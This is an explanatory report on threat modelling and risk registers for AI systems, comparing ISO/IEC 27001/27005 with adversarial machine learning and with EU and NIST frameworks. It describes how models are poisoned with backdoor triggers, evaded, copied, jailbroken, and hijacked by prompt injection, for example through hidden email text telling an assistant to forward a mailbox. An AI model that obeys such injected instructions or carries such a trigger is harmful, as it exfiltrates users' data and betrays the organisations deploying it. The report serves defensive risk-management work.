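# Threat modelling for AI security testing under ISO 27000-series standards and AI risk management frameworks

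## What security standards and adversarial machine learning each mean by a threat

Threat modelling means working out who or what could harm a system, how, and with what result, before choosing and testing defences. Organisations do this for their information systems as part of a management routine. They list the assets worth protecting, ask what could go wrong, rate the risks, choose and test controls, and have someone accept the remaining risk. International standards describe this routine, and an organisation that follows it can obtain a certificate.

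An AI system infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Researchers have found many ways to attack this inference rather than the computer it runs on. Adversarial machine learning, the field that studies these attacks and the defences against them, has its own way of describing an attacker. In this field, "threat" has a slightly different meaning than in security standards, and a team testing an AI system under a certified security programme works with both meanings.

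### The standards and their current editions

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish the 27000 series. Four of its roughly one hundred standards matter here. ISO/IEC 27001 sets the requirements for an information security management system (ISMS), which consists of the policies, risk process and controls that an auditor can certify. ISO/IEC 27002 gives guidance on the controls and is the source of the control list in Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001. ISO/IEC 27005 gives guidance on carrying out the risk process, and ISO/IEC 27000 is an overview of the family. An organisation that claims conformity with ISO/IEC 27001 must meet every requirement in its Clauses 4 to 10. The other three standards are not binding, so the organisation can ignore ISO/IEC 27005 if its own risk process meets those requirements.

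Three of the four date from 2022. A December 2025 status table from JIPDEC (2025), a Japanese institute that reports on the responsible committee, lists ISO/IEC 27001 (with one amendment), 27002 and 27005 as published, with no revision under way. The ISO (2022) catalogue entry also lists the fourth edition of ISO/IEC 27005 as published.

In July 2026, ISO published the sixth edition of its overview, ISO/IEC 27000, which the foreword describes as "no longer a terminology document" (ISO, 2026). According to *Slimline ISO/IEC 27000 published*, a note on a specialist website, the edition drops 65 definitions and keeps 12. ISO/IEC 27001 has no definitions of its own and cites ISO/IEC 27000 without a date, which means the latest edition, so it now refers readers to this shortened list. ISO/IEC 27005 is a better source for the meaning of "threat" because it has its own list of definitions. The new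 overview lists companion standards with controls for telecommunications, cloud services and energy utilities, but none for AI. Its table of contents does not include ISO/IEC 27090, the guidance on threats to AI systems.

### The risk process, step by step

Before assessing the risks to a company laptop that holds customer records, for example, an organisation sets its criteria. ISO/IEC 27001 (ISO, 2022) requires two kinds, one for how much risk the organisation will accept and one for how it will carry out assessments. Repeated assessments must produce "consistent, valid and comparable results".

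The organisation next identifies risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its information, which are the risks that the wrong people read it, that somebody alters it, or that it is missing when needed. ISO/IEC 27005 provides the terms for this step. It defines a threat as a "potential cause of an information security incident" that can damage a system or harm an organisation (ISO, 2022). A vulnerability is a weakness of an asset or control that can be exploited. In the example, the records are the asset, theft is the threat and an unencrypted disk is the vulnerability. The organisation also assigns each risk an owner, who has the accountability and authority to manage it.

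In the analysis, the organisation estimates the potential consequences of the theft and its realistic likelihood, which together give the level of risk. In the evaluation, it compares that level with the criteria it set at the start and ranks the risks for treatment.

An organisation can treat a risk by stopping the activity that creates it (such as keeping customer records on laptops), removing its source, changing its likelihood, changing its consequences, sharing it with another party by contract or insurance, or retaining it by informed decision. Encryption changes the consequences of a laptop theft because the thief cannot read the records. After choosing its controls, the organisation compares them with Annex A to check that it has not missed a necessary one. The annex has 93 controls in four groups, compared with 114 controls in the 2013 edition, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013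 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*.

The outcome goes into the Statement of Applicability, which lists the necessary controls, the reasons for including them, whether the organisation has implemented them, and the reasons for leaving out any Annex A control. Annex A is not exhaustive. A note in ISO/IEC 27001 allows organisations to design their own controls or take them from any source, which matters a good deal for AI systems.

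The risk owner then approves the treatment plan and accepts the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after treatment. ISO/IEC 27005 notes that residual risk can contain unidentified risk, so the owner also accepts any risks the assessment missed. The organisation repeats the assessment at planned intervals and whenever a significant change is proposed or occurs.

Practice varies by firm. *Operationalising Information Security Management* (2026) describes a financial-technology company that turned the requirements into twelve steps. Its assessment team consists of the information security official, the head of IT, one person from IT operations and one from IT audit. They value the assets, then look for vulnerabilities in their security procedures and in vulnerability assessment reports. Impact, on a five-point scale, depends on the asset's value and the estimated business loss. Likelihood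 depends on how frequent the threat is and how well existing controls work. A score of 1 to 19 counts as negligible and falls within the firm's risk appetite, with a term of twelve months; 20 to 39 counts as minor, with a term of six. The cycle closes only when the risk owner has approved the residual risk. This is only one company, but most security managers will find the arrangement familiar. Scoring likelihood requires knowing how often the threat occurs, and none of the four team members has a job title that involves building or training models.

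Risk identification changed more than any other step in the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27005. The previous edition set out separate activities for identifying assets, threats, existing controls, vulnerabilities and consequences. According to PECB, a training and certification body, the new edition no longer spells these out and instead describes two approaches. The event-based approach starts at a high level, with the sources of risk and their effect on interested parties, and produces strategic scenarios, such as a competitor wanting the customer list. The asset-based approach starts from particular assets and, according to the compliance software firm Drata, follows the attacker's path from one connected asset to the next, such as from a laptop to its unencrypted disk. Both lead to risk scenarios, and an organisation can use them together.

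The annex of techniques also addresses what an attacker wants. In Standards Australia's *AS/NZS ISO/IEC 27005:2024* (2024), the Australian and New Zealand adoption of the standard, the annex's headings include "Risk sources and desired end state", followed by strategic scenarios, examples of threats, examples of vulnerabilities and operational scenarios.

### The threat model in adversarial machine learning

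In research on attacks against models, a threat model is a stated set of assumptions about one attacker. A claim that a model resists attack is meaningless unless it specifies what the attacker knows and can do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a taxonomy of such attacks. *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2025), a presentation of that work, sorts them along four dimensions.

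NIST classifies attacks on machine learning by the learning method and the stage of learning, chiefly whether the attack comes during training or after deployment. It also classifies them by the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge. The four goals are to disrupt access to the model (availability), to make it give wrong output (integrity), to learn about its training data or parameters (privacy), and to get round the restrictions that the owner of a generative system has placed on its use (misuse). Capability covers what the attacker controls, which may be some of the training data, the model, the source code, or only the queries they send. A white-box attacker knows the model fully, a black-box attacker sees only its inputs and outputs, and a grey-box attacker has partial knowledge of it.

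These assumptions can be very exact. A common one for an image classifier *f* is that the attacker knows every parameter of *f*, may turn an image *x* into *x′* as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount *ε*, and succeeds if *f*(*x′*) differs from the correct label. *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) also classifies attacks by how specific the wrong result has to be and by the time and effort the attacker puts in.

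Five classes of attack come up throughout the literature.

An evasion attack uses an input crafted to make a trained model err. For example, a malware writer keeps altering a program's code until a detector classifies it as legitimate. The attack happens after deployment, targets integrity and does not change the detector. The attacker may have a full copy of the detector or see only its classifications.

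In a poisoning attack, which happens earlier, the attacker tampers with the training data, or with a pre-trained model that others will build on, to change how the finished model behaves. In one variant, the model works normally unless an input contains a trigger, such as a small sticker in the corner of a photograph, that it has learned to associate with the answer the attacker wants. Vassilev states that poisoning about 0.001% of the data, or one item in 100,000, can be enough to cause failures.

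In model extraction, the attacker copies a model, or its behaviour, by querying it. For example, a rival could subscribe to a credit-scoring service, send it carefully chosen applications, and train its own model on the applications and their scores. The rival does not need to know how the original model works internally.

Membership inference is an attempt to learn from a model's outputs whether a particular record was in its training data. Suppose a hospital has trained a model only on patients with a certain disease. An attacker who already has someone's medical details submits them, and the model responds with unusually high confidence. This suggests the person was in the training set and therefore has the disease.

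Prompt injection targets models that take instructions in ordinary language. The attacker places instructions in the model's input, either directly or inside content the model reads, to make it act against its intended use. For example, an email might contain a line of white text on a white background telling an AI assistant to forward the mailbox to an outside address. The danger is greater with agents, AI systems that use tools and accounts to carry out tasks in several steps. Vassilev points out that an attacker who hijacks an agent can make it run code or send data out of its environment.

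The rival with the subscription does nothing that access control would normally stop. An honest customer could have sent any one of the queries. The same may be true of the person probing the hospital model, and it is often true of the malware writer. In such cases, a security team will not find a point where the attacker got past a barrier.

Research threat models rarely cover who would have reason to mount the attack, how often that happens, or how much a successful attack would harm the organisation. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the NIST taxonomy as "primarily technical and threat-focused", with less on governance and on managing a system through its life. Breier and colleagues go further than most. They list motives from financial gain and industrial espionage to revenge and fame, and attackers from hobbyists with little equipment to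 state-sponsored groups with nearly unlimited resources. They also separate the immediate impact of an attack from later consequences such as lost customers and fines. Their paper is about risk management, however, and papers that present a new attack seldom include this kind of analysis.

### The two side by side

The table sets the elements of the standard procedure against those of a research threat model.

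| Element | ISO/IEC 27001 and 27005 | Threat model in adversarial machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a threat | Any potential cause of an incident, including accidents and natural events | Deliberate attacks only |
| Motive | A place in the annex of ISO/IEC 27005 ("desired end state") | Usually blank |
| What the attack damages | Confidentiality, integrity or availability of information | Availability, integrity or privacy of the model and its data; also misuse |
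| Knowledge of the model | Blank | White-box, grey-box or black-box |
| Access | Rights to systems and information; blank on what a permitted user can learn by querying | Control of training data, model or source code, or queries alone |
| Stage of the life cycle | No fixed stages; a new assessment at intervals and on significant change | Training or deployment |
| Frequency | Realistic likelihood, which the organisation must assess | Usually blank |
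| Consequence for the organisation | Required | Usually blank |
| Who accepts the remaining risk | The risk owner | Blank |

Security standards and adversarial machine learning could in principle fill in most of each other's blanks. A few rows need more care.

"Threat" has a wider meaning in the standards than in adversarial machine learning. ISO/IEC 27005 recognises human, environmental and technical sources of risk, including floods and unintentional mistakes by administrators. Vassilev's presentation classes errors, hallucinations and security flaws in the underlying platform as "inherent" risk and reserves the adversarial category for motivated attackers. A team that takes its threat list only from the adversarial machine learning literature would miss a large part of what an ISMS has to cover.

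The goals also match only partly. Both sides include availability and integrity, and NIST's privacy goal is close to confidentiality, but misuse has no obvious counterpart in the security standards. If a user persuades a company's chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, the company's records are still secret, unaltered and available. One could stretch integrity to cover this case because the system no longer behaves as its owner intended, but ISO/IEC 27001 refers to the integrity of information, so a strict reader could leave the incident off the risk list. AI risk management frameworks cover it more easily because they also count harm to people outside the organisation.

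Breier and colleagues argue that the general frameworks predate attacks on models and miss the risks those attacks bring. A model gets its behaviour from data rather than from a specification, its outputs are never certain to be correct, and its range of possible inputs is too large to test exhaustively. An attacker might lower the model's success rate slightly without anyone noticing. *FRAME* (2025), which presents a method for rating attacks on machine learning, also argues that existing risk assessment frameworks are robust for conventional threats but not designed for these attacks.

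The complaint is half right. Both papers propose new frameworks, which creates some incentive to find fault with existing ones, and Breier and colleagues themselves suggest using ISO/IEC 27005 to keep the risk analysis repeatable. ISO/IEC 27001 does not exclude attacks on models, since its requirements are deliberately generic and its list of controls is open to additions. But no step in the standard prompts a team to ask whether the attacker has a copy of the model or how many queries a customer may send. A team that does not already know to ask these questions can complete every required document without considering them.

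European standards bodies are trying to combine the two meanings. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), a draft on the cybersecurity of AI systems that may still change, has separate clauses for AI-specific vulnerabilities, threats and risks, much as a security manager would expect. It also has a heading for assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, but this comes under adversarial testing, three clauses after the one on identifying threats. That looks late, because the attacker's knowledge affects how likely an attack is to succeed, and the team will already have rated the risk.

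Some steps of the standard procedure, but not all, can be applied unchanged to attacks on AI systems. An organisation can set acceptance criteria, name a risk owner, draw up a Statement of Applicability and schedule the next assessment without knowing anything about models. Existing procedures for software flaws can also handle some of the attacks. For example, Vassilev warns that files in common model formats can run hidden code when a program loads them, and cites entries for two such flaws in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

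Risk acceptance is a less certain case. It takes the same form for AI, but Vassilev reports that AI algorithms have no information-theoretic guarantee of security, and that researchers have proved some protections impossible. An owner who accepts a model's risk may therefore be accepting a weakness that no later control will remove.

The remaining steps are harder when the asset is a fraud filter instead of a laptop. The filter works as its makers built it but errs on transactions that somebody has designed to pass, so the firm cannot point to a flaw like missing encryption. If the firm has never caught such a transaction, it has no frequency to enter under likelihood, and it cannot tell whether nobody has tried or every attempt has succeeded. It can add a control, but it needs to know how many failed attacks, by what kind of attacker, would show that the control works. Identification, likelihood,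 the choice of controls and testing all depend on facts about models that the standard procedure does not supply. It is still an open question whether adversarial machine learning research can supply them in a form that a risk owner could sign and an auditor could check.

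## Loss to the organisation and harm to people as two kinds of risk

When a laptop with customer records goes missing, the organisation that owned it rates the risk mostly by its own loss. Customers matter in that rating because their complaints, lawsuits and departures cost the organisation money. This is the usual point of view in the 27000 series, which protects information on behalf of the organisation that holds it.

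AI risk frameworks cover harm to people as well as loss to the organisation. A bank's credit model can work exactly as the bank intended, with no attacker and no leak, and still refuse loans to people who would have repaid them. An ISMS would record little of this, but an AI risk framework treats it as a risk to the applicants, regardless of how much the bank loses. Attacks on AI systems can cause both kinds of damage in any proportion, so a team rating an attack has to know which kind it is rating.

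### Two definitions in one draft standard

The European draft prEN 18282 uses both meanings within a page of each other. In the May 2026 text, CEN-CENELEC defines "cybersecurity risk for AI systems" as the potential for loss or disruption from an incident, combining the size of the loss with the probability of the incident. The wording comes from the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU law on the security of digital products. A note based on ISO/IEC 27000 adds that threats exploit vulnerabilities in the system's assets "and thereby cause harm to an organization".

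A few entries later, "risk" on its own is given the definition in the AI Act, the EU's law on AI systems, which is the combination of the probability of an occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm. This definition does not mention an organisation, and the Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

The two definitions look like the same sum with different things in the last column, but the probabilities differ as well. One is the probability of an incident, *P*(*I*), and the other is the probability that somebody suffers harm, *P*(*H*). They are related as follows:

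*P*(*H*) = *P*(*I*) × *P*(*H* given *I*) + *P*(no *I*) × *P*(*H* given no *I*)

As an invented example, suppose there is a 5% chance that someone poisons the credit model this year. If they do, there is a 40% chance that an applicant is harmed. If they don't, there is still a 10% chance that an applicant is harmed through ordinary error. The probability of harm is then 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 11.5%. A security team that used 5% as the risk under both definitions would understate the risk to applicants by more than half. Blocking every attack would only reduce that risk to 10%.

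The draft, prEN 18282, also widens what counts as an incident by referring to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the AI system or its assets, whereas ISO/IEC 27001 refers to those of information. The draft also classes direct prompt injection as an attack, which makes the case of the chatbot that explains how to make a weapon easier to classify than it is under ISO/IEC 27001.

### How security enters the AI frameworks

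NIST's voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) has the broadest list of possible victims: individuals, groups, communities, organisations, society, the environment and the planet. Its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI include "secure and resilient" as well as safety, privacy and fairness. NIST lists adversarial examples (the inputs used in evasion), data poisoning and the theft of models or training data as common security concerns, and refers readers to its existing cybersecurity guidance for much of the detail.

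The framework has four functions. GOVERN covers policies, responsibilities, an inventory of AI systems and the handling of suppliers. The organisation uses MAP to work out what the system is for, who could be affected and how much risk it will tolerate, and to document the likelihood and magnitude of each impact. MEASURE covers evaluation of the system, with separate entries for security and resilience (MEASURE 2.7), privacy (2.10) and fairness (2.11). The organisation uses MANAGE to rank the risks by impact, likelihood and available resources, and then to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept them.

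Whether an attack is tested depends mostly on the MAP function. The security evaluation in MEASURE 2.7 concerns security "as identified in the MAP function", so testers may never try an attack that nobody thought of during mapping. ISO/IEC 27001 has the same weakness, since an attack missed during risk identification may also go untested.

In an ISMS, the risk owner accepts residual risk on behalf of the organisation, which will also bear most of the loss. *Framing Risk*, an online excerpt from the NIST framework, however, points out that the residual risk of an AI system falls directly on end users or affected individuals and communities. Under MANAGE 1.4, the organisation documents this risk to users and to whoever acquires the system, which informs them but does not involve their formal acceptance of the risk.

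NIST says it is also revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House asked for references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change to be removed. These topics all concern harm to people or society rather than security. A team that takes its list of harms from the framework should therefore record which version it used.

ISO 31000 sets out the general vocabulary of organisational risk management, and ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on adapting it to AI. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), a comparison of the main AI governance instruments, explains that ISO/IEC 42001 puts risk management inside a certifiable AI management system with the same structure as ISO/IEC 27001. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 has 38 controls under nine objectives, and an organisation records its choice of controls in a Statement of Applicability, much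 as it would for an ISMS.

Clause 6.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 includes risk assessment and risk treatment, which security managers will recognise from ISO/IEC 27001, and an AI system impact assessment, which has no equivalent there. The impact assessment concerns consequences for individuals, groups and society, and a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42005, gives guidance on it. Dhiman describes risk in ISO/IEC 42001 as organisational risk plus this assessment. The standard thus covers both kinds of risk in one management system, and an attack such as poisoning belongs in both the risk assessment and the impact assessment.

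The AI Act is binding law. Most of its duties fall on providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that put such systems on the market or into service under their own name. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products (Annex I) or has a listed use such as recruitment or credit scoring (Annex III). Article 9 requires a risk management system for each high-risk system, and Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 15(5) covers resilience against outsiders who try to alter the system's use, outputs or performance.

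These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for AI in Annex I products. In May 2026 the EU institutions agreed to postpone them, and Dhiman gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. The change entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review (2026). One stated reason for the delay was that the supporting standards were late. Once the EU adopts them as harmonised standards, a provider that follows them can presume it conforms with the matching parts of the Act.

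prEN 18282 supports Article 15(5). The standard for Article 9 is prEN 18228, also in draft, which appeared in May 2026 as CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management*. As Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, the standards bodies aimed to finish their AI Act standards in the last quarter of 2026 and allowed the most delayed drafts to skip a final vote if the first went well.

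The approach in prEN 18228 comes from product safety. Its term "risk management file", for example, comes from the standard for medical devices. The provider sets criteria for acceptable risk, looks for hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, controls them, and monitors the controls for as long as the system is in use. The document covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those that arise from damage to property or the environment. Its scope states that it is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations".

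This process can still include attackers, because the provider has to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which a note explains can be intentional. prEN 18282 offers methods for finding AI-specific threats and risks, which the provider can then consider in the wider process, but it does not set up its own risk management system. The security team will have rated the AI-specific risks as losses to an organisation, while the wider process covers only harm to people. Someone therefore has to estimate how likely each incident is to hurt somebody, and how badly, before the provider can use the ratings in that process.

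### Attacks that one kind of rating misses

Suppose an attacker uses membership inference on the hospital model discussed earlier to learn of a patient's disease, then tells the patient's employer. The hospital sees one ordinary query. An ISMS covers this attack because it breaches the confidentiality of the patient's information. But a firm that scores impact by asset value and estimated business loss, as the financial-technology company described earlier does, would probably score it low. The firm's loss depends on somebody discovering the breach and complaining or imposing a fine, while the patient can lose a job even if nobody does.

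Some attacks on third parties do not appear as risks in the ISMS. If a fraudster uses a company's speech service to imitate someone's grandson on the telephone, the company's information stays secret, unaltered and available, and the company still receives its subscription fee. Under prEN 18228, this could count as foreseeable misuse. In the NIST framework, it is a potential impact on an individual, to be identified during mapping. A team that works only from its existing security risk list could miss it even if it follows the procedure correctly.

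In other cases the organisation is the only victim. A rival that copies a credit-scoring model by querying it benefits from the lender's investment, but applicants get the same scores as before. That loss alone is outside the scope of prEN 18228, but prEN 18282 includes model extraction among the confidentiality attacks, and NIST counts organisations among the possible victims. A lender that replaced its ISMS risk assessment with a process built on prEN 18228 could therefore overlook the theft. The theft may also lead to harm beyond the lender, since someone with a copy of the model can use it to practise evasion attacks on the original.

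An attack that makes a model discriminate is harder to classify. Suppose someone adds false repayment records to the credit model's training data so that it gives lower scores to applicants from one district. The security team would call this poisoning, an attack on integrity that loses the bank some good customers and may bring a fine, while the people responsible for fairness would see a biased model that refuses credit to people who deserve it. Both are right, and the European drafts divide the matter in the same way, with poisoning in prEN 18282 and bias management in prEN 18283.

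The two teams would also look for different things. A fairness evaluation can show that the model treats the district badly, but old, untampered lending records could produce the same pattern. If the bank mistakes the attack for ordinary bias and retrains the model on the same data with a correction for that district, the false records remain and the attacker can keep adding more. If the security team removes the false records and closes the case, the bank may not check whether the cleaned model is fair or contact the applicants it has already turned down.

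*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) sorts threats to AI systems into nine domains, with separate domains for poisoning and biases. Huwyler reports that all 133 incidents from a public database fitted the taxonomy. This result offers limited reassurance for a case like this one, because an incident that belongs in two domains also counts as fitting, and the count does not measure whether two people would put it in the same domain.

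### One register or two

A risk register lists an organisation's risks with their ratings, owners and treatment. An organisation with an ISMS already has one. To rate harm to people as well, it can add a second consequence scale to that register or start another register and link the two.

The case for a single register is that the attack, the vulnerable model and many of the controls are the same whether the harm falls on the organisation or on people. A team that has tested a defence against poisoning can use the result for both ratings. NIST argues in *Framing Risk* that treating AI risks together with others, such as cybersecurity and privacy, gives a more integrated outcome and saves effort. Dhiman also recommends one register, though of controls rather than risks. The organisation would link each control to the requirements it serves, and record the risk verdicts under the AI Act, the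 NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 separately. A system can be high-risk in law even when the organisation itself measures little residual risk. The proposal is reasonable in theory, but Dhiman acknowledges that nobody has validated it in field studies.

A single register fails when someone combines the scales for organisational loss and harm to people. The table shows invented ratings from 1 to 5 for three of the attacks above. Each score is likelihood multiplied by consequence.

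| Attack | Likelihood | Loss to organisation | Harm to people | Score using the average consequence | Score using the higher consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference on the hospital model | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7.5 | 12 |
| Extraction of the credit model | 3 | 4 | 1 | 7.5 | 12 |
| Poisoning that makes the credit model discriminate | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 |

If the organisation accepts any score up to 8, averaging the two consequences makes all three attacks acceptable, including the two that seriously harm people. Using the higher consequence puts all three above the limit, but harm to the hospital patient and loss of the lender's trade secret still both score 12. It is safer to keep both consequence columns, give each its own limit and never add them up. Even then, the single likelihood column is a simplification, because the probability of an attack differs from the probability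 that it hurts someone.

Huwyler maps each domain of threat to business losses, including legal and reputational ones, so that an organisation can estimate its exposure and set aside reserves. But Huwyler also notes that the AI Act judges severity by harm to society, which is distinct from a firm's own exposure. In a register that measures only business losses, a harm that leads to no fine or bad publicity would count as zero.

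Separate registers protect the scale for harm to people. The people who rate harm to patients or applicants can be different from those who rate harm to the firm, with different expertise and their own limits. They can also consult affected communities, as NIST suggests. Separate registers also suit the European drafts, because a provider that follows prEN 18228 has to keep a risk management file on risks to people anyway, and an informative annex to prEN 18282 recommends including AI in the ISMS.

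The link can be modelled on ordinary corporate risk management. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a NIST draft, describes how risk registers kept at lower levels of an organisation feed into an enterprise risk profile for its senior managers. A hospital could likewise keep a security register and an AI harm register, give the membership inference attack the same identifier in both, and include both ratings in its enterprise risk profile.

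Linked registers fail when the teams that keep them don't coordinate. For example, the security team learns of a new attack and raises its likelihood, but nobody updates the corresponding entry in the AI register, or each team assumes that the other is handling the poisoned credit model. A subtler problem arises when risks are reported to executives. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), the notice announcing Witte's draft, describes expressing technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms so that executives can compare them with other risks. That helps them divide a budget, but the patient's lost job may fit none of those categories, in which case its rating in the second register would not reach the people who decide.

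For a small organisation that only uses AI systems, one register with a column for each kind of risk is probably enough, since two registers that nobody keeps consistent are worse than one. A provider of high-risk systems has a stronger reason to keep separate registers. In either case, someone with the authority to stop a release has to see the rating of harm to people before anyone converts it into a figure for the organisation's losses.

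### Requiring an assessment without a method

Huwyler complains that the AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 all require or recommend that organisations assess risk without prescribing how. The description is accurate. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the method to the organisation, and NIST neither prescribes a risk tolerance nor treats its four functions as a checklist. A team can follow any of them closely and still not know how to turn a successful poisoning test into a rating. (Researchers have proposed scoring methods for attacks on models, but these frameworks do not require any of them.)

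Defenders of the NIST framework answer that this is deliberate. In February 2026 the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations asked the US Commerce Department to keep the framework's core structure through the revision. According to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026), they praised it as "robust, flexible, voluntary and risk-based" and noted that companies had invested heavily in using it. NIST intends the framework to work in any sector and for any use, and a method for rating attacks on a credit model would not suit a surgical robot well.

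Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since Huwyler offers a taxonomy to fill the gap and the associations represent companies that would have to follow a stricter method. The associations' reply is still good, though limited. ISO/IEC 27001 also leaves the method open, and organisations have managed to work with it, partly because it requires consistent, valid and comparable results.

But this neutrality is only partly by design. NIST acknowledges a lack of consensus on robust and verifiable ways to measure AI risk, and adds that where questions of risk tolerance remain unresolved, a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable. NIST could not have prescribed an agreed method in 2023 because none existed. Neutrality is sensible when an organisation can choose among several sound methods, but it helps much less when the organisation has to invent one.

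Freedom to choose the method is also easier to defend for losses to the organisation than for harm to people. A company that underrates its own losses bears the consequences itself, but if it underrates harm to loan applicants, the applicants bear them, and the company may even profit from having chosen a lenient scale. prEN 18228 partly addresses this by requiring the provider to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it does not specify acceptable levels. Two lenders could test the same credit model against the same poisoning attack and get the same result, and one could release the model while the other held it back, each in line with its own criteria.

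## Assets, threats and vulnerabilities in a system that learns

Before two lenders can disagree about how serious a poisoning attack is, both must recognise that an attacker could damage their training data. An inventory drawn up for conventional systems may list the customer database and the server that runs the credit model, but omit the copy of the records used to train the model, and even the model itself. If an assessment starts from assets, anything missing from the inventory will probably be missing from the threats, ratings and tests too.

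### What an AI inventory adds

Besides training data, an AI inventory should include fine-tuning data, a smaller set used to adapt a trained model to a particular task. The weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. A system prompt contains standing instructions that the operator adds to every user's input. A retrieval store is a collection of documents, such as product manuals, that the system searches for material to add to the model's input. Agents also have a memory, which holds notes from one task for use in the next, and permissions, which determine the tools and accounts they can use.

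The European draft prEN 18282, from CEN-CENELEC, lists AI-specific assets in a normative annex, so a provider that claims conformity will have to follow the annex. The draft's examples of threats and vulnerabilities are only informative. The draft also defines a system's configuration to include system prompts and the settings that connect the model to other software, which is sensible because someone who edits a system prompt can change a chatbot's behaviour without changing the weights.

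Some components that matter are outside the organisation. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, places eleven types of attack on a diagram of an AI system. The diagram includes external knowledge sources and connected external systems as well as the model and its data.

The table shows who typically holds each asset when an organisation runs a model itself and when it uses one through a supplier's interface.

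| Asset | Example of damage | Organisation runs the model | Supplier runs the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | False repayment records distort a credit model | Organisation, unless it started from a pre-trained model | Supplier |
| Fine-tuning data | A few altered examples change how the model handles one task | Organisation | Both, if the organisation provided the examples |
| Weights | A thief copies the file | Organisation | Supplier |
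| System prompt | A user gets the model to reveal it | Organisation | Organisation, which sends it to the supplier |
| Retrieval store | An outsider plants a document containing instructions | Organisation | Usually the organisation, which sends extracts to the supplier |
| Agent memory | A planted note affects later tasks | Organisation | Either |
| Agent permissions | A hijacked agent sends out files from its own account | Organisation grants them | Organisation grants them |
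| The model's decisions | A fraudulent payment goes through | Organisation relies on them | Organisation relies on them |

The supplier arrangement is common. Vassilev notes that few organisations can develop their own models, and few own all the data needed to train one. A company that uses a supplier's model cannot examine the weights, check the training data for poisoning or see for itself when the supplier replaces the model. The model still belongs on the company's inventory, even though the company does not own it, because an asset is anything of value that the risk process is meant to protect, and the company depends on the model's answers.

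A workable entry would list the service as the asset, name the supplier as holder of the weights and training data, and record the model version, because a test result for one version may not hold for the next. ISO/IEC 27001 requires a new risk assessment when a significant change occurs, and a new model version is arguably such a change. However, the company can respond only if the supplier announces it.

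If a company that sells a product built on someone else's model counts as the product's provider under the AI Act, it has to show how it protects assets it cannot inspect. CEN-CENELEC allows alternative measures where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", provided the company justifies them in the technical documentation. For example, a company that cannot examine the training data could look for signs of poisoning in the model's outputs. It is unclear how much of this an assessor would accept.

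### The Tartu study

*Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems* (Karagjaur, 2025), a master's thesis from the University of Tartu, is the most detailed attempt to connect attacks with assets. It separates business assets, such as information and processes, from system assets, the software and hardware that support them.

The seven business assets are training data, input data, model parameters, intellectual property, the development process, the model's operational data (intermediate results it holds in memory while running), and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent pieces of text). The seven system assets are the model, its input interface, the training system, the hardware, the software components, the supporting IT infrastructure, and a processing system that contains the last three.

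Karagjaur searched four academic databases for attacks in early 2024, got 220 results and selected 45 sources. These yielded 13 classes of attack and 24 variants, with the 13 classes counted among the 24. For each variant, the thesis lists the asset, the security property at stake, the vulnerability, the attacker's knowledge, the method, the harm and possible controls. An assessor could turn each description into a risk register entry by adding a likelihood and a rating of the harm.

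Some entries need correcting first. The example of model extraction is listed under the confidentiality of input data, but the attacker copies the model and the stated harm is a loss of intellectual property. The examples for two hardware attacks also appear to be swapped, with the entry on malicious circuitry describing someone measuring power consumption and vice versa.

Only two of the attacks come from research specific to language models: jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to break its restrictions, and the recovery of text from embeddings. Karagjaur argues that the remaining attacks carry over because language models share the weaknesses of other learning systems. This is plausible, but the thesis has no experiments on these attacks.

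Karagjaur validated the scheme by mapping its system assets onto Mistral Small 3.1, a model with public weights, and by sending that model 100 jailbreak prompts from a public collection. Six of the seven assets were fully present, giving a completeness score of 0.93 out of 1, which matches counting the seventh as half. Of the prompts that applied, 78% produced harmful output, and 70% still did with an official safety measure switched on.

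The completeness score shows that the assets in the scheme exist in a real system, but not that the scheme includes every asset a real system has. The scheme has no separate entry for system prompts or for an agent's memory and permissions. The jailbreak test confirms that one of the 24 threats is real and that one safety measure does little to stop it. Neither exercise had a security team use the scheme to assess its own system, which would have been a better test of the scheme's usefulness.

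### ISO/IEC 27090 and its omissions

ISO/IEC 27090, published in October 2026, gives guidance on security threats to AI systems throughout their life cycle. An organisation does not have to follow it to be certified under ISO/IEC 27001. Work on the standard began in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. *AI security standard 27090*, a blog post written when the standard was a final draft, notes that a lot had happened in AI since then.

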